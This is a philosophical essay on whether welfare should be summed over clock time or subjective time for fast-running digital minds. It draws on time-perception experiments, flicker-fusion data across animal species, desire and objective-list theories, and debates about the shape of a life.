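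If everything in the participants' brains had run 36 per cent faster during the fall, they should have read about 79 per cent of the digits correctly. They did much worse, and no better than a control group who stayed on the ground. Stetson and colleagues suggest that fear produces richer memories, which make the fall seem longer afterwards. If they are right, the extra time in the participants' stopwatch estimates is not extra time spent afraid, so a defender of the subjective-time view has no reason to count it.

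Schukraft points out in Rethink Priorities' *Does critical flicker-fusion frequency track the subjective experience of time?* that the participants knew they were safe, and that twenty people may be too few to reveal a small effect. He suggests repeating the experiment with first-time skydivers. But even real danger doesn't reliably make time seem slower. In a survey he also mentions, only 15 of 28 fighter pilots who had ejected from their aircraft said time had seemed to slow down.

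### Oddballs and flickering lights

Distortions also occur without danger. In *Time and the Brain*, Eagleman, Tse and colleagues describe experiments that Tse's group published in 2004. People saw or heard a series of mostly identical items, and an unexpected one seemed to last longer than the rest, although all lasted equally long. The overestimate can reach about 50 per cent and takes hundreds of milliseconds to peak, about as long as people need to turn their attention to something.

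Tse's group explained this by proposing that the brain measures time by counting how much information it processes, on the assumption that it always works at the same rate. If attention doubles the rate of processing, the count doubles too, and twice as much time seems to have passed. In *Expansion and Compression of Time Correlate with Information Processing*, Wutz, Shukla and colleagues report a link of this kind in a task in which people had to count items.

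According to the counter theory, the attentive person processes more per second, which is what Kalish's measure of experience counts. But the person's experience did not speed up as a whole. The flicker that Lee discusses did not slow down, and Pariyadath and Eagleman (2007), in *The Effect of Predictability on Subjective Duration*, found that the pitch of a sound did not drop either.

In *Subjective Duration Distortions Mirror Neural Repetition Suppression*, Pariyadath and Eagleman (2012) showed people a series of lines at one angle followed by a line at a different angle. The more repetitions came before the odd line, the longer it seemed to last compared with the others. They conjecture that the repeated lines seem short because the brain responds less and less to something it expects, and that the odd line seems long only by comparison. If welfare depended on apparent duration, each throb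 of a regularly throbbing toothache would count for less than the one before, even if it hurt just as much. That is hard to accept, which gives some reason to doubt that apparent duration, as measured in these experiments, is what makes a long pain bad.

Flickering lights seem to last longer than steady ones. Herbst, Javadi and colleagues (2013), in *How Long Depends on How Fast*, showed people lights flickering at rates from 4 to 166 times a second. A light that flickered four times a second for 2 seconds seemed to last as long as a steady light shown for 2.7 seconds. Only flicker that people could see had this effect. Faster flicker sometimes produced a measurable response in the brain but did not change judged duration. A recent preregistered study with 19 participants, *Toward understanding the role of visual hierarchy in flicker-induced time dilation*, also found that flickering displays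 seem to last longer than static ones, by similar amounts whether the brightness or the content changed.

Nobody would say that looking at a flickering lamp makes a toothache a third worse. A defender of the subjective-time view can agree, since the lamp changes only how long the light seems to last. But the defender then has to say what would count as a change in the toothache's subjective length, and these experiments don't measure that.

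A 2012 study by Nobuhiro Hagura and colleagues, which Rethink Priorities contrasts with the free-fall result, found something more like a real speed-up. While people prepared to make a quick reaching movement, images seemed to last longer, flicker seemed slower, and they detected more letters in a rapid stream. Three of the expected signs of a faster brain appeared together. The speed-up was brief and the study tested only vision, so it doesn't show whether a pain felt during that moment would have been worse.

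### Whether human experience comes in frames

Measuring a pain by its number of experiential frames makes sense only if experience comes in frames. Mogensen cites several findings that support this idea, the most familiar of which is the wagon-wheel illusion. In films, a turning wheel can seem to roll backwards because the camera takes separate pictures. If the wheel turns 350 degrees between pictures, it looks as if it has moved back by 10 degrees. People can also see this illusion without a camera, in steady light, which suggests that vision also takes in the scene as a series of samples.

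In a 2020 study by Michael Herzog and colleagues, people watched a stream of vertical lines containing small sideways offsets. Two offsets in opposite directions cancelled out if they came within 450 milliseconds of each other. The researchers then used three offsets, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. Only the first and second cancelled, although the second and third were just 160 milliseconds apart. If the brain combined everything within a sliding window, the closer pair should have interacted too. The result fits better with fixed windows, one of which closed between the second and third offsets.

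Other researchers connect frames with the alpha rhythm, an electrical oscillation in the brain that repeats 8 to 12 times a second. People are more likely to see two flashes as one if both fall within the same cycle. In 2020, Giovanna Mioni and colleagues applied weak alternating currents to the scalp to speed up or slow down the rhythm. Participants judged whether new items lasted as long as a duration they had learned, and their judgements shifted with the rhythm. This is the closest experiment to one that changes a person's frame rate, but it measured judged duration. Also, if the alpha rhythm sets the frame rate, the fastest rate in its normal range is only one and a half times the slowest.

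Peter White, a psychologist who reviewed the case for frames in 2018, doubted that the evidence supports any particular frame length and pointed out that a rhythm in the brain's activity need not be a rhythm in experience. Herzog's windows last about 450 milliseconds and an alpha cycle about 100, while Schukraft gives around 40 as the shortest interval that people experience as longer than an instant. Depending on which figure is used, an hour of pain would contain 8,000, 36,000 or 90,000 frames. Eagleman and colleagues conclude that the brain has no single processing speed. People can detect some visual changes within a few dozen milliseconds. But when a patch alternates between two colours beside bars that alternate between two directions, people can match each colour to its direction only at fewer than six changes a second.

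This uncertainty matters little for a sped-up copy of a mind, because all its processes speed up together, but anyone comparing a human with a bee has to choose which process to measure.

### Flicker fusion in other animals

The critical flicker-fusion frequency is the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. In people it is about 60 flickers a second. Researchers have measured it in at least 70 species, either by training animals to choose a flickering window over a steady one or by recording the retina's electrical response. The values run from 6.7 in the cane toad to 200 in the honeybee, and about two-thirds of the species tested have lower values than humans.

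Flicker fusion rate probably doesn't measure subjective time, because it would imply implausibly large differences between closely related animals. The human rate is about 60 Hz, so if it measured subjective time, an animal's rate would equal the number of human minutes in one hour of its life. An hour of pain would count as 27 minutes in a rainbow trout and 72 in an Atlantic salmon, and as 20 in a tokay gecko and 80 in a green iguana.

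Flicker fusion also varies with the light. It falls in people when a room is dim, but Rethink Priorities notes that a fly's buzz does not change pitch to them, and nothing else seems to speed up. So only an animal's highest value, measured in the best conditions, could indicate its subjective time. Even this value may reflect fast reflexes that never reach consciousness, as when a person pulls a hand off a hot stove before feeling the burn. Schukraft thinks the measure is more informative about a ground squirrel, which has to decide whether a predator has seen it and which alarm to call, than about a tsetse fly, which may follow fixed routines.

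He turns these considerations into probabilities. He gives a 45 per cent chance that humans sometimes undergo real changes in subjective time. If they do, he thinks it 90 per cent likely that species differ as well, and if they don't, 55 per cent. That gives

0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.71

for differences between species. He then gives a 55 per cent chance that flicker fusion roughly tracks these differences in suitable animals, assuming they exist, which brings the total to about 0.39.

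Flicker fusion is one of 13 possible indicators of subjective speed in Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities. Others include reaction times, the density of neurons and the resolution of hearing and smell. He estimates that songbirds and honeybees have 2 to 10 times as many subjective moments per second as people. Songbirds hear fine timing 3 to 5 times better than humans do, and honeybees can separate two smells that arrive 6 milliseconds apart. He doubts that any species experiences time more than ten times faster or slower than people do.

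Schukraft himself raises a good objection to the evidence from birdsong. A fluent listener can follow fast speech that a learner cannot, but the talker's lips don't seem to move more slowly to the fluent listener. Songbirds may likewise just be good at hearing birdsong. The reply is that learners improve with practice, while no amount of practice lets a person hear what a finch hears. That shows a lasting difference in hearing, but finches could have sharper hearing without experiencing time differently.

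Measuring the speed of conscious processing would give better evidence. Schukraft suggests testing animals for the attentional blink. People asked to spot two targets in a rapid series usually notice both if the targets are 100 milliseconds or more than about 700 milliseconds apart, but often miss the second if the gap is around 300. If a songbird instead missed the second target at 100 milliseconds, that would suggest that its attention as a whole runs faster, not only its hearing.

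### Rating a pain afterwards

Asking people who have just been in pain may not show how its length affects its badness. In a 1993 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a short time. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in longer while the water warmed slightly, though it still hurt. Most of them chose to repeat the longer trial. Colonoscopy patients' later ratings likewise correlate with the pain at its worst moment and at the end of the procedure, but hardly with the procedure's length.

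Schukraft concludes that if doctors want patients to report less pain, so that more people agree to the procedure, lowering the peak pain helps more than shortening the examination. He does not conclude that the extra minutes of pain are harmless.

These results don't favor either view of welfare, because the longer cold-water trial lasted longer both by the clock and in the volunteers' experience. If ratings hardly change when a pain lasts several times as long, they would also hardly change if a brain ran several times as fast, so unchanged ratings would not show that speed is irrelevant.

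### Why dragging pain might weigh more

Pain tends to make time drag, and people in good moods tend to say it passes quickly. Mogensen reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so the following figures are only an illustration. If a minute of pain felt like 72 seconds and a minute of equally strong pleasure felt like 48, ten minutes of each would feel like twelve minutes of pain and eight of pleasure. The two would cancel out if weighed by clock time, but weighed by felt duration they would leave a person worse off by the equivalent of four felt minutes of pain.

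The same event can seem long or short depending on how someone feels about it. The review *The mind's clock in sport* describes research by Campbell and Bryant in which novice skydivers who had been more afraid later gave longer estimates of how long the jump took, and those who had been more excited gave shorter ones. Merely expecting pain may also make time seem longer. *Opposing Subjective Temporal Experiences in Response to Unpredictable and Predictable Fear-Relevant Stimuli* describes an early experiment by Hare in which people overestimated the time between two clicks when an electric shock followed, though the design could not separate the effect of expecting the shock from that of the shock itself.

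It is doubtful that any of this makes pain matter more. The experiments mostly measure judgements of how long something lasted, and for short intervals these have little to do with how fast time seems to pass. Reports of time dragging are more relevant, but they may describe an additional bad feeling. Figdor gives the example of a shopper in a slow supermarket queue who becomes impatient and may attribute the feeling to the length of the wait. If dragging pain works like this, a patient with toothache suffers from both the toothache and her impatience for it to end. That is worse on every view, including the clock-time view, but the reason is that she has two bad feelings, not that the toothache has become longer. Multiplying the pain by its felt length would then count the impatience as extra toothache, and might count it twice if her pain rating already included it.

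The asymmetry between pain and pleasure also does not distinguish fast minds from slow ones. If pain drags for a person, it drags just as much for her emulation at any speed, so the ratio of one and a half would apply to both. That ratio could make a life with equal amounts of pleasure and pain bad on balance, but it would not make an hour of the emulation's life count for more than an hour of hers.

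### Tens of per cent and a factor of 1,000

The human distortions described here range from about 35 to 50 per cent, whereas a speed factor of 1,000 is an increase of 99,900 per cent, which is too far to extrapolate responsibly. The more serious problem is that the two changes differ in kind. In the laboratory, one part of a person's experience, such as a surprising picture or a remembered fall, gets out of step with the rest, but all parts of an emulation's experience speed up together. Even a reliable finding that people care about a 36 per cent stretch would therefore leave open whether a mind that feels no stretching lives through more.

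Warming or cooling the whole brain would come closer to a real change of speed. Schukraft lists body temperature among the many things that affect judgements of duration. Suppose an experimenter could safely warm people enough to speed up all their neural processing by about a tenth, and could check on a display like Stetson's that their vision had sped up to match. The experimenter could then offer them money at random moments to let a mild pain continue for another minute. If they demanded about a tenth more while warm but rated the pain as equally strong, that would support Lee's claim that people treat a faster hour as more pain. If they demanded the same amount, defenders of the subjective-time view would have to explain why people are indifferent to a change that is supposed to increase their pain.

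Neither outcome would be decisive, because a clock-time theorist could say that the warm participants were mistaken about how much pain they were in. Evidence that human experience has no frames would count more directly against the subjective-time view, because it would rule out one of the two accounts of felt duration that Mogensen examines, and with it the simplest account of what that view counts. Evidence that a faster brain feels pain more *intensely*, in proportion to its speed, would remove most of the disagreement, because the two sums would then agree. Evidence that songbirds think several times faster than people would raise Schukraft's 71 per cent but would do little to answer Mogensen's doubts about whether such differences matter.

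## Counting desires, achievements and friendships in a fast life

Hedonists only have to choose whether to sum pleasure and pain over clock time or subjective time. Desire theorists and objective-list theorists count other things, such as puzzles solved and friends made. A mind at *s* = 1000 achieves some of these a thousand times faster than a human and others no faster.

### Counting satisfied desires

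The simplest desire theory adds one for every desire a person satisfies and subtracts one for every desire that goes unmet. This counts wanting a biscuit as much as wanting a sick child to recover, so a better version weights each desire by its strength. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) adds a condition he calls concurrence, under which getting something benefits a person only while she still wants it. Someone who longs for fame today and becomes famous after losing interest gains nothing. On his theory, the benefit depends on how strongly she wants fame while she has it and how long the wanting and having overlap, not on how long she wanted it beforehand.

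Let *N* be the number of desires someone satisfies, *d* the strength of each, and *L* the length of this overlap. The three totals are then

*N*,  Σ *d*  and  Σ *d*·*L*,

and unmet desires subtract in the same way.

Take desires about one's own thinking first. Suppose a human solves ten puzzles a day and wants to solve each for its own sake. The copy solves ten in each of its own days, which makes 10,000 in a clock day, and it wants each solution as much as she does. On the first two counts it gets a thousand times as much from a clock day as she does, and nobody has had to decide which clock measures welfare. (Heathwood counts only basic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake. This stops the copy from running up its total by wanting every small step towards a solution.)

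The dispute arises again under the third count. If the copy wants to listen to a 90-minute symphony in its virtual world, its desire and its listening overlap for 5,400 seconds of subjective time and 5.4 seconds of clock time. Heathwood gives no rule for choosing between these two durations, and he doesn't need one for human listeners.

He does suggest treating desires as occurring at instants, or over very brief intervals, so that a change in strength is just one desire replacing another. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, objects that this gives far too much weight to processes. If each interval lasts a second, 90 minutes of football contains 5,400 satisfied desires, while reaching the summit of Everest contains one. The objection is weaker for a fast mind if the intervals are measured in clock seconds. A football match in the copy's virtual world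 would last about five clock seconds and so contain about five satisfied desires, while reaching a virtual summit would still contain one. It would be odd if speed alone made outcomes a thousand times more important relative to processes, so a desire theorist who counts this way has a reason to use the copy's own seconds.

Weighting by strength requires a way to compare the strength of desires in different minds. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, the standard theory of choice defines the strength of a preference only relative to the same agent's other preferences. Multiplying all of them by ten would change none of the agent's choices. Some philosophers fix the scale by giving every agent equal weight. If each whole life gets equal weight, the copy's 10,000 puzzles share the same fixed total as the human's ten, so running faster doesn't increase the copy's total. If each agent gets equal weight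 at each moment, the copy's total depends on how many moments it is counted as having. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods could give a thermostat as much weight as a person. For an emulation, a more natural answer is to give its desires the strength they had in the original brain.

### Wishes that are a month or 82 years old

Heathwood reports in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that nearly all desire theorists give more weight to stronger desires, but that they agree less about whether to give more weight to desires someone has held for longer. Kalish finds it hard to deny that fulfilling a desire held for several years matters more than fulfilling one that is a few minutes old. Mariqueo-Russell proposes measuring a desire by both its average strength and how long someone has held it. Otherwise, a driver's sudden urge to shout at another motorist could count for more than a moderate,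 lifelong wish to finish a book.

Suppose the copy wants a human sculptor to finish a statue, and she takes 30 clock days. The wish is then a month old by the clock and 82 years old in subjective time. If its weight rose in proportion to its age, the choice of clock would change that weight by a factor of a thousand. But Mariqueo-Russell thinks each extra stretch of time should add less weight than the one before, so that weak old wishes don't outweigh strong new ones. If the weight rose with the logarithm of the wish's age in days, for example, the wish would weigh only about three times as much in subjective time as in clock time. The choice of clock would still matter on a theory like this, but much less.

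A fast mind can also change its desires sooner in clock time. Heathwood's example is a man who wants for years to go skydiving on his 40th birthday but dreads the idea when the day comes. It seems better for him not to jump, however long he wanted to. Suppose a typical wish lasts a month in its owner's own time. A human's friends then have a month to grant her wish, while the copy's friends have 43 minutes. If concurrence is right, granting the copy's wish after that doesn't benefit the copy.

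Heathwood mentions a different view, Dale Dorsey's, on which fulfilling a past desire benefits someone retroactively, at the time when she had the desire. On this view, if the copy lost interest in the statue after ten subjective years, the sculptor's later success would still make those ten years better. Among humans the two views differ mainly in unusual cases like the skydiver's, but for the copy they would differ on most of what slow people do for it.

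### Waiting for a slow world

One clock day lasts about 2.7 years for a mind at *s* = 1000. A colleague who takes ten minutes to answer a question keeps the mind waiting for a week. An eight-hour overnight cell culture takes eleven months, and a government's four-year term lasts four thousand years.

So the copy gets a thousand times as much from a clock day only if it can satisfy all its desires without outside help. Suppose a human satisfies twenty desires a day, of which ten concern her own thinking and ten require other people to do something. If other people still do ten things a day for the copy, it satisfies 10,000 + 10 = 10,010 desires, or about 500 times as many as she does. In general, if a share *p* of her satisfied desires needs no outside help, speed multiplies the total by

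1 + *p*(*s* − 1).

This is 1,000 if *p* is 1, and 1 if *p* is zero.

That sum leaves out unmet desires. In each of its own days, a copy with the human's character will form ten desires that depend on other people. That makes 10,000 in a clock day, of which 9,990 will go unmet. If an unmet desire cancels a satisfied one of the same strength, the extra unmet desires cancel the extra puzzles it solves, and the copy's total is 10,000 + 10 − 9,990 = 20, the same as the human's.

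A sensible fast mind would want less from slow people. According to desire theories, its life would then go very well, because it wants what it can get. But Heathwood notes that it seems unfortunate when someone who can't have what he really wants changes his desires to match what he can have, and a desire theory may be unable to account for this. A copy that used to care about its human family and now cares only about puzzles would be an example, because it has lost something that a count of satisfied desires doesn't include.

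Whether waiting is itself a loss depends on what the copy wants. Mariqueo-Russell distinguishes desires for immediate fulfilment, like a child's wish to open presents before Christmas, from desires with a wide window, like wanting to go for a walk some time before sunset. The child's desire is frustrated for as long as she waits, while the walker's is frustrated only if the sun sets first. If the copy wants the statue now, its desire is frustrated for 30 clock days, or 82 subjective years. If it wants the statue at some time in its life, it loses nothing by waiting, provided the statue arrives.

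Even for impatient desires, speed does not make the wait worse relative to the reward. If the copy waits a clock day for something and then enjoys having it for a clock day, the wait and the enjoyment are equally long in both clock time and subjective time, just as they are for a human. The wait is longer only relative to everything else the copy does. A hedonist would add that waiting is bad only if it feels bad, which depends on how well the copy can occupy itself and whether it gets bored.

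### Trivial desires and desires about a whole life

If every satisfied desire adds to welfare, a fast mind can raise its welfare by wanting trivial things. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that want there to be at least fourteen stars, or want someone to press a particular red button at least once. At *s* = 1000, a mind that wanted a new button pressed every second of its own time could have 86.4 million desires satisfied in a clock day.

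Derek Parfit described a human version of this problem, which Heathwood retells. In it, Parfit offers to inject someone with a drug that will make her wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose, and promises her a lifetime's supply. If every satisfied desire counts, she should accept. Parfit thought few people would, and took this as a reason to count only "global" desires, which concern a person's whole life or a large part of it.

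On a global theory, the clock that matters is the one the subject cares about. A mind that wants 80 years of its own life can have them in 29 clock days, while one that wants to see how the century turns out needs the rest of the century. A reader of *The Subject in Subjective Time* reached a similar conclusion without Parfit's restriction. The reader cares about both subjective and clock time, because it would be bad to miss time in which to change the world. The reader suggests asking what individual people prefer instead of looking for one correct clock.

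This is attractive, but it doesn't cover every case. Most people who want "a long life" have never had to specify which clock they mean, and someone who woke up as an emulation wouldn't have either. Heathwood also objects that some people have no desires about their lives as a whole. A sped-up infant's toothache would still matter, even though the infant could not say which clock it cared about.

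### Knowledge and achievement

Speed affects each of the goods on an objective list differently.

The value of knowledge seems to depend on what someone knows, not on how long she took to learn it. If the copy started studying mathematics on Monday morning, by Thursday night it would know what a human knows after ten years of study. Knowledge that depends on new observations comes more slowly. The copy can work through every existing paper on cell biology in a few clock days, but it still has to wait for an overnight culture, which takes eleven months of its subjective time. An objective-list theorist might also think that understanding something is good for each year that one understands it, and she would then have to say whether those years are measured in clock time or subjective time.

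For achievement, Shulman and Bostrom draw on Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas's account, in which an achievement is more valuable the more it results from practical reasoning, and the best ones meet challenging goals through plans that divide into sub-plans, which divide again. A plan with five parts, each with five parts of its own, has 25 tasks at its lowest level however quickly someone works through them. So running the copy faster doesn't make a single achievement more valuable, but it lets the copy finish more of them in a clock year, or attempt one that no human could live to complete. A project that needs 500 years of thought would take it six months. Shulman and Bostrom imagine "super-achievers" who never lose motivation or focus, but a mind could be designed with those traits and still run at *s* = 1.

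Difficulty complicates this, because what is hard for one mind may be easy for another. In a chess game with five minutes per player, the copy has three and a half subjective days to think. If it beats a human of the same ability, it has achieved less than she would have by beating it. Outdoing others is less of an achievement when they are slower, though the copy could restore the value of winning by competing against minds as fast as itself.

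Other achievements depend on processes that the copy can't speed up. Bringing up a human child takes 18 clock years however fast the copy runs, which is 18,000 subjective years. The achievement may be no smaller, but the copy could have lived hundreds of human-length lives in that time.

Moral virtue and the appreciation of beauty, which are also on many lists, depend even less on hours. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and perfect motivation, in which case it would gain nothing from years of practice. The copy can look at a painting as well as anyone, but it could not enjoy a live orchestra, because a tuning note of 440 vibrations a second would reach it as less than half a vibration per subjective second, far too slow for a human ear to hear as a note. It would need a recording sped up a thousand times.

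### Friends at different speeds

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might consist of loyalty, an understanding of each other's personalities and interests, and a history of doing things together. If so, they think digital minds could perhaps maintain more and deeper friendships than humans, and for far longer. For a fast mind, this depends on who its friends are.

Suppose the copy talks to a human friend for an hour every week. By the clock, they share 52 hours a year, as in an ordinary friendship, but the copy lives through 19 years between calls. If it stays at full speed during a call, the hour lasts 42 days, most of which it spends waiting for the next syllable. Over 80 subjective years, which pass in 29 clock days, the friends would speak about four times.

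The three constituents suffer to different degrees. Loyalty might even be greater in a copy who still calls after 19 subjective years. Shared history builds up at the normal clock rate, so there is very little of it relative to the length of the copy's life. Mutual understanding probably suffers most, but only on the friend's side. The copy has had years to think about a friend who has lived only a week since their last call, while she is trying to understand someone who has aged 19 years.

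None of this applies to friends who run at the same speed. Two copies at *s* = 1000 can have a weekly conversation 52 times in under nine clock hours, and neither outgrows the other between calls. But they need to be near each other. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so a question sent that far would arrive more than a minute later in subjective time. At *s* = 1,000,000 it would arrive almost 19 hours later, so friends that far apart would have to exchange written messages instead of talking.

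The table compares a mind at *s* = 1000 with a human in each of these cases. Its rows run from goods that grow with speed to goods that shrink with it.

| Good | In one clock day | In one subjective day |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, proofs and plans the mind can complete alone | 1,000 times as many | The same |
| Time with friends at the same speed | 1,000 times as much | The same |
| Value of one achievement of a given complexity | The same | The same |
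| Moral virtue | The same | The same |
| New knowledge from experiments and events outside | About the same | A thousandth |
| Time with friends at ordinary speed | The same, with less mutual understanding | A thousandth |
| Value of beating an ordinary-speed opponent | Less for each win | Less for each win |

By these measures, a fast mind would therefore live better among other fast minds. A single emulation running at high speed among humans gets the full benefit of its speed only in activities it does alone.

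### Theories with no duration term

Some of these theories seem to escape the dispute about clocks altogether. If welfare were just a list of achievements with values *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the total would be

W = Σ *a*ₖ,

and no clock appears in it. Kalish makes the same observation about any theory that counts events. If someone compresses or stretches a life, the number of achievements or satisfied desires in it stays the same.

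A theory that counts achievements doesn't have to choose a clock, but it still has implications for fast lives. Suppose Simone wrote three good books in 80 years, and her copy lived the same life in an hour. The copy also wrote three good books, so an achievement theorist has to say that the two lives are equally good in this respect. A clock-time theorist who thinks an hour of life cannot be worth as much as 80 years must either reject the achievement theory or limit her claim to pleasure and pain. She might well limit her claim, since Mogensen's case for clock time is mainly about pleasures and pains. Someone could accept that case and still think that Simone's copy achieved as much as Simone did.

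Few theories of welfare count only events, though. Kalish thinks that a love lasting decades gives a life more meaning than one lasting months, and suggests that some goods may depend on both how much happens and how long they last. Simone's copies have as many anniversaries as she did. But if the length of a marriage matters apart from what happens in it, the theorist still has to say whether the one-hour copy's marriage lasted for decades or for less than an hour.

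Pain makes duration especially hard to leave out. A desire theorist can say that a toothache is bad because the sufferer wants it to stop. If she counts this as one frustrated desire, a five-minute toothache is as bad as an hour-long one of the same strength. She could count a new desire each time the sufferer thinks "I wish this would stop", but then someone who reads a book through a dull toothache and has the thought once would count as suffering less than someone in equal pain who has it twenty times. To avoid both results, she has to count the toothache's duration, and then she needs to know whether an hour of toothache at *s* = 1000 lasted an hour or six weeks.

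## Whether a lifetime's welfare is the sum of its moments

After settling how long a toothache lasts, a theorist must still say how much worse it makes the sufferer's life. John Broome's *Weighing Lives* (2004) splits such problems into steps. A person's health, social relations and other goods at a given time combine into how well off she is at that time. Her levels of welfare at different times then combine into how good her life is. The simplest account of the last step is temporal additivity, which adds the levels up. Both the clock-time sum, ∫ *w* d*t*, and the subjective-time sum, ∫ *w* dτ, assume it.

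On a graph with time along the bottom and welfare up the side, the total is the area under the curve. If someone spends *D*₁ years at level *w*₁, *D*₂ years at level *w*₂ and so on, the total is

W = Σ *w*ₖ*D*ₖ,

and it comes out the same whichever years come first.

If a lifetime's welfare is the sum of its moments, the order of good and bad times cannot matter in itself. A good year adds the same amount whether it follows a bad year or a better one, unless the contrast makes the person better off during that year. It also adds the same amount whether it rewarded years of effort or just happened to follow them.

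Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example from the philosopher Larry Temkin. One life consists of five twenty-year stretches at welfare levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another has the same stretches in reverse order. Each life's welfare, summed over its years, is 5,000. If the last stretch of the declining life were at level 12 instead of 10, its total would be 5,040, and an additive theorist would have to call it the better life.

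### An improving life and a declining one

Velleman's *Well-Being and Time* (1991) gives the best-known case against additivity. It compares two lives. The first starts with a deprived childhood and early setbacks, then brings success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The second starts with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then slides through disasters in midlife to misery in old age. The retirement in the first is as good as the childhood in the second, and the total of momentary welfare is the same in both. Velleman thinks most people would call the improving life better. His argument needs only the weaker claim that this judgment is reasonable, because additivity rules it out from the start.

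An additive theorist can reply that people who prefer the improving life haven't accepted that the sums are equal. Perhaps they assume that adults feel triumph and misery more deeply than children do. Velleman doubts this, because people explain the preference by saying that it is better for a life to get better than to get worse. That is fairly weak evidence, since people can be wrong about why they prefer something, and nobody can picture 80 years of welfare well enough to check that two sums match.

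He also borrows an argument from Connie Rosati. If welfare adds up, a happy childhood permanently raises the lowest total the life could reach. Yet nobody reading about a happy childhood in a biography thinks the subject is already "fifteen years to the good". An additive theorist may accept that a happy childhood counts in this way, because it seems natural to say of someone whose life later fell apart that she at least had a happy childhood.

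Velleman's more persuasive cases concern how events are connected. In one life, ten bad years of marriage end in divorce, immediately followed by a happy second marriage. In the other, the first marriage survives the same ten bad years and becomes happy because of what the couple built during them. The two lives are equally good day by day, but the bad years were wasted in the first and laid the foundation for the later happiness in the second. Similarly, someone who learns from a misfortune redeems it, while someone who suffers the misfortune and then learns something equally valuable from an encyclopedia only offsets it.

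He concludes that no formula applied to levels of welfare can give the value of a life, even if it takes their order into account. He thinks this is because people assess welfare at a moment by looking only at that moment. A judgement about someone's finances ignores how money interacts with her health, so adding her financial welfare to her physical welfare doesn't give her overall welfare. For the same reason, he thinks, separate judgements about Monday and Tuesday don't add up to a judgement about both.

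In a note, Velleman allows that a life with virtually no story, such as that of someone kept semi-conscious and inactive from birth to death, would be only as good as the sum of its moments. If the copy in the sun existed only for its pleasant hour, its life would be close to this, and his view would not help decide whether the total is 1 or 1,000.

Velleman treats animals differently. He assumes that a cow cannot think of itself as lasting through time, so it cannot care about one sequence of moments more than another. He infers that a cow can fare well or badly only at particular moments, and that these moments do not add up to anything, "not even to zero". If he is right, there is no total to compute, in either objective or subjective time, for a cow or for a honeybee that lives through several times as many moments per second as a person. But then two hours of pain would be no worse for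 a cow than one, which is a good reason to doubt the inference.

### Why a rise might be better than a fall

Philosophers who think the shape of a life matters disagree about why. Michael Slote thinks goods count for more when they come later. He compares a politician who reaches high office after years without power with one who holds the same office in youth and never regains it, and considers the first more fortunate. He also thinks the prime of life counts for much more than childhood or old age.

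Velleman tests whether a lifetime's welfare is the sum of its moments by imagining a politician who doesn't know his own age and can choose to have ten years of success in his thirties or his fifties. Velleman suspects that the politician would be indifferent if he knew nothing else. He would care only if he learned that success in his fifties would be the peak of a slow rise, while success in his thirties would be followed by a sudden decline.

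Joshua Glasgow instead holds that becoming worse off is bad in itself, in addition to the harm of being badly off afterwards. Dorsey objects to both Glasgow and Slote with an example. A man enjoys a football game on Friday, drinks too much, and spends Saturday and Sunday recovering. In another version, he is ill on Friday, improves on Saturday, and enjoys a game on Sunday. The second weekend has the better shape, but Dorsey thinks it is no better than the first. He would say the same of someone who existed only from Friday to Sunday.

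Dorsey's other example involves two people who spend their whole lives attached to machines that stimulate pleasure. One machine starts low and rises, and the other starts high and falls by the same steps. If these lives contain only bare pleasure, he can't see why its order should matter.

Dorsey concludes that a life's rising shape has no value of its own, but is usually a sign of a successful long-term project or some other good connection between events, which is valuable. A star footballer who peaks at 33 and a baseball manager who wins his greatest title in his seventies can both have excellent lives, because the shape of each life suits its project.

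Bruckner, in *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, argues that desire theorists can explain why a life's shape seems to matter without giving shapes any value apart from what people want. Dorsey doubts that desires for a particular shape are the whole explanation, because a dramatic recovery seems to matter even if the person never wanted her life to slope upward.

### Putting the story inside the sum

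Additive theorists can keep their sum if a life's shape affects how well off people are at particular moments. The simplest version of this reply suits hedonists such as Fred Feldman. People enjoy looking back on how far they have come, and it hurts to remember better days, so an improving life usually contains more pleasure than its mirror image, and the sum already counts that pleasure. But the two lives Velleman describes have equal sums even after counting it, so this reply explains why people find rising lives attractive without showing that the rising life in his pair is better.

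Dorsey's version goes further, because it lets the connections between events change how much a moment is worth. Suppose someone wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the trophy for the best footballer. Dorsey thinks that moment is less good for him than it would be for a player who had worked for the trophy for years. If Dorsey is right, the sum of the moments' values already includes the effect of those connections.

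The difficulty is that later events would have to change how good earlier moments were. Velleman points out that nobody says a deprived childhood was less bad because the child's hopes came true at forty. Ben Bradley, quoted in Bramble's *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, imagines a pianist who gives up a great deal in September to practise for a concert. If her later success made her well off in September, it is hard to see what she sacrificed.

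Dorsey thinks his version and Velleman's can rank all lives in the same order, and that nobody has a reason to prefer one to the other unless they already accept or reject additivity. If he is right, his form of additivity rules out little, because order and story can matter as long as they enter through *w*. Stephen Campbell's *When the Shape of a Life Matters* (2015) also distinguishes two things people mean by a life's shape. He argues that one can be good or bad for people at particular moments and that the other cannot be good or bad for them at all.

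Bradley's *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being* (2021) gives an account on which later events don't change the value of past moments. Bradley starts from basic goods and evils, such as single pleasures and pains, and finds the value of a time or a life by adding up the ones it contains. Someone who thinks the shape of a life matters can allow some basic goods and evils to last a long time. "Ten years of effort that led to success" could be one such good, and it would add value to the life without making any month of those years better.

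### No welfare at a time

Bramble denies that anyone has a level of welfare at a moment or over a year. He argues that real welfare gives people reasons to act for its own sake, unlike the "welfare" of a newly serviced car, and that only the welfare of a whole life does this. A parent who hopes that a baby's life will go well hopes for a happy childhood as part of that life, and doesn't count the childhood a second time. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds, and the total would be absurd if each second and every longer stretch added to the value of the life.

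Bradley answers that this is ordinary double counting. If two people are each happy to degree 10, the situation is worth 20, and it would be a mistake to add another 20 for the pair. Similarly, a childhood and the life that contains it can both matter, but the life's total already includes the childhood's pleasures, so they should not be added again.

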